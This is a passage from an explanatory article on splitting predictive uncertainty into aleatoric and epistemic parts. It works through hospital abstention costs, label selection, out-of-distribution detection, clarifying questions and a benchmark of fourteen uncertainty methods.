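| 0.75 | 0.090 | 0.163 | the poorly learned one |
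| 1 | 0.020 | 0.200 | the poorly learned one |

The order reverses at λ = 0.58. No single score can give the right order for every hospital, because a score fixes one order and the hospitals' limits may require the other. Someone who knows both parts can change the weight.

### Choosing which inputs to label

In active learning, an engineer chooses which unlabelled inputs are worth labelling. Total entropy can be a poor guide because it can be the same for an experienced doctor and an inexperienced colleague, even though a new label would teach the experienced doctor almost nothing.

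If the aim is a better classifier, the ideal score for a single label is the expected fall in the risk of the retrained model:

gain(x) = R(D) − E[R(D with x and its label added)]

R(D), the risk over the whole population after training on the data D, differs from the regret at x. Suppose one group contains one patient in 1,000 and has a regret of 0.2, while another contains half of all patients and has a regret of 0.02. If one label halved the regret in the group it came from, it would lower the overall risk by 0.0001 if that group were the small one and by 0.005 if it were the large one.

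Calculating the gain exactly would require training a new network for every possible label of every candidate, so engineers use scores that take less compute. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* compares two of these scores, mutual information and the entropy of the averaged prediction. Using mutual information to choose which candidates to label led to better predictions than using entropy, even though entropy was usually the better estimate of how much uncertainty unlimited data would remove. This may be because mutual information estimates the gain from the next label better than it estimates the long-run gain.

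In *probly*, by contrast, total uncertainty consistently beat epistemic uncertainty on two tabular datasets and did at least as well on CIFAR-10. One of the best strategies was to label the inputs with the smallest gap between the two largest class probabilities, which doesn't require Q. *probly* suggests that noise is high near the boundary between classes, where labels are useful.

Hofman and colleagues compared measures of epistemic uncertainty for choosing which images to label, and the zero-one measure worked best on handwritten digits and several sets of medical images. This measure ignores disagreement that does not affect the predicted class, so the engineer does not pay for labels that would only refine a probability. The comparison did not include total uncertainty, so the result does not contradict *probly*'s.

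The choice between the parts and the total can make very little difference. Paplhám and colleagues started with 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and added 1,000 more in each of nine rounds. With one version of dropout, accuracy averaged 78.6% over the rounds when they chose images by the epistemic part, 78.8% by the aleatoric part and 78.7% by the total. Choosing images at random gave 77.6%.

They also chose labels by the true regret, which they could calculate for images with repeated labels. On seven of the DCIC datasets, standard scores from the same network led to higher accuracy than the true regret in 79 of 81 comparisons. On APPA-REAL, a collection of faces whose ages several people had guessed, the true regret beat random choice. A perfect estimate of the regret can therefore help in choosing labels, but it does not do so reliably.

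When many labels are chosen at once, the information they provide can overlap. If the two-point belief from the earlier section applies to two identical photographs, labeling either one provides 1 bit, but labeling both still provides only 1 bit. A list of the highest-scoring inputs may therefore contain a lot of repetition.

### Flagging unfamiliar inputs

To flag inputs from a new source, the best score is the ratio

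p_new(x) / p_train(x)

where p_train is the density of the training inputs and p_new that of the new ones. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a threshold on this ratio catches the largest possible share of new inputs for any given rate of false alarms. In the earlier example of normal distributions with means of 0 and 2, the ratio is 7.4 at x = 2 and 0.0025 at x = −2.

The ratio does not depend on the labels or the loss, so neither the total nor the epistemic part is the right score in general. An engineer who cannot predict what the new inputs will look like cannot calculate the ratio, and may use disagreement or a density method instead. Hofman and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and compared three epistemic measures on images from other collections. For an ensemble tested on photographs of places, the AUROC was 0.856 for mutual information, 0.846 for the Brier measure and 0.758 for the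 zero-one measure. They warn that the ranking of the measures may depend on the kind of shift.

### Asking a clarifying question

A chatbot can ask the user a question before it answers. Suppose that in two conversations it assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of two years. In the first, the user has asked when "the world war" ended. In the second, the user has asked for the date of an obscure treaty, and the chatbot cannot determine which year is right. The total entropy is 1 bit in both.

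Asking which war the user meant would help in the first conversation described earlier. In the second, asking what the user meant would not help, but looking up the treaty would. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and either action has a loss of 0.1, the chatbot should ask in the first conversation and look up the treaty in the second. It can use the total to calculate that a guess has an expected loss of 0.5, but not to determine which action would reduce that loss.

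When deciding whether to ask the user a question, the relevant score is how much the reply is expected to reduce the uncertainty. Some researchers call this reducible uncertainty epistemic and others call it aleatoric. *probly* offers a related method, input clarification, that splits a language model's total uncertainty into the two parts. A developer who uses such a split needs to know which part a question would reduce, regardless of what that part is called.

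### A benchmark of fourteen methods

These differences would remain even with perfect measurements. Paplhám and colleagues built a one-dimensional regression problem in which they knew the true curve, the noise and the density of the data. The curve changed rapidly in one region, another had few training examples and a third had strong noise. For each task, they selected the top 20% of inputs by the best score for that task. Only 26% of the inputs selected for abstention by risk or by regret were selected for both. The overlap between abstention by risk and each of the remaining tasks was at most 1%.

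To see whether this matters for real methods, the researchers tested fourteen of them on CIFAR-10H, eight DCIC datasets and APPA-REAL. They used the repeated labels as the true label distribution to calculate each network's regret. The table shows how five of the methods ranked on CIFAR-10H when their epistemic estimates served as the score. The last two columns use log loss. The variational network samples its weights from a learned Gaussian distribution.

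| Method | Detecting very different images | Choosing labels | Abstaining to reduce risk | Abstaining to reduce regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 2 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Deep Deterministic Uncertainty | 1 | 13 | 5 | 5 |
| Evidential network | 6 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| SNGP | 11 | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Variational network | 13 | 14 | 3 | 4 |

Across all fourteen methods, the ranking by regret correlated at only 0.04 with the ranking for detecting very different images and 0.18 with the ranking for choosing labels. Random variation between training runs does not explain these weak correlations, because the regret rankings from different runs had an average correlation of 0.93. The rankings typically agreed about as weakly on the DCIC datasets. On APPA-REAL, the regret and detection rankings agreed more closely, with correlations of 0.64 for the more similar images and 0.47 for the very different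 ones.

The evidential network came first on the regret task, where methods are scored on how well they rank their own predictions by regret, not on how low their regret is. Its regret was much higher than the deep ensemble's, and it was right less often (90.3% compared with 95.9%). It also won without separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, since its estimates of the two ranked the images almost identically, with a correlation of 0.999.

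This was possible because the total risk and the regret had a correlation of 0.99 across the images. When the two rank images alike, a single number is nearly optimal for every choice of λ. The methods' rankings for risk and regret were also correlated, at 0.96.

Risk and regret differed more when the researchers trained networks on the full distribution of annotators' labels, because more of the remaining loss was then noise. On one set of tree photographs, the correlation between the two rankings of methods fell to 0.25. The gain from having both parts was small even in such cases, where it should be largest. The researchers measured each method's distance from the best possible trade-offs, with 0 for the optimum and 1 for a random order. On the two datasets where risk and regret clearly differed, the best weighted sum of a method's two estimates gave typical distances of 0.40 and 0.28,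 only 4% and 9% smaller than its best single estimate gave. The researchers chose the weights on the test images, so a hospital would probably gain even less.

### Starting from the decision

As mentioned earlier, *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* derives the measure of uncertainty from the decision and its loss. If a person with beliefs p can take an action a, and ℓ(a, z) is the loss when the outcome is z, the uncertainty is

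h(p) = min over a of E[ℓ(a, z)]

For the hospital that can diagnose or call a specialist, the uncertainty is the smallest of 10p, 1 − p and 0.5. It is 0.2 when p is 0.02, 0.5 when p is 0.3, and 0.1 when p is 0.9. Entropy, by contrast, is the same when p is 0.1 as when p is 0.9.

The same measure gives the value of new information. Suppose p is 0.3 and, as in the earlier example, a blood test would change it to 0.9 for a quarter of patients and 0.1 for the rest. The test would lower the hospital's expected loss from 0.5 to 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.4, so it is worth up to 0.1. A test that changed p to 0.2 or 0.4 with equal probability would lower the entropy by 0.024 nats on average, but it would be worthless here because the hospital would call the specialist after either result.

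For training data, the expected reduction is

h(current beliefs) − E[h(beliefs after m more examples)]

How much new examples reduce uncertainty depends on the loss, how the model learns and how the engineer collects the examples. Collection matters in Young's example because only labels at X = 1 were useful. Bickford Smith and colleagues see no single "reducible" part independent of these choices. They recommend estimating the reduction for a realistic number of examples instead of an infinite one.

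The estimate requires a model of data the engineer has not yet collected. The engineer usually has to simulate those data with the current model, which may be wrong, and the errors are likely to grow with m. Bickford Smith and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. They also acknowledge that people often do not know what their loss function should be.

### Keeping parts for uses not yet known

The main argument for general-purpose aleatoric and epistemic parts is that the maker of a classifier may not know who will use it or for what. Hofman and colleagues take a middle position, keeping the total and both parts but choosing the loss for each task. They use the task's own loss for abstaining, zero-one loss for choosing which inputs to label, and log loss for detecting unfamiliar inputs. The first choice follows from their proof, while the other two rest mainly on experiments.

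A maker could leave the choice to its customers by supplying the output of every network in an ensemble. Suppose two networks give "diseased" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, so the mutual information is 0.091 bits. With the other costs as before, a hospital that pays 0.5 for a specialist should diagnose disease whichever network is right, so learning which one is right has no value. A hospital that pays 0.2 should diagnose disease at 0.9 but call the specialist at 0.6, so learning which network is right would lower its expected cost from 0.2 to 0.15. Each hospital can calculate this value from the two outputs, but not from the mutual information.

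The outputs would not reveal an error that all the networks share. A customer who wants to detect unfamiliar inputs may also need information about the training data.

General-purpose estimates of the parts may be most useful for monitoring, before anyone has decided what to do. In an example from *probly*, a random forest learned continuously from a stream of data. When the inputs changed abruptly, the epistemic estimate rose briefly and then fell as the forest learned, while the aleatoric estimate and the total stayed high. An engineer who saw only the total would not have known whether to wait for more data. This is one demonstration, and in many of the earlier tests the two estimates rose and fell together, so an engineer should check such a signal against new labels before acting on it.
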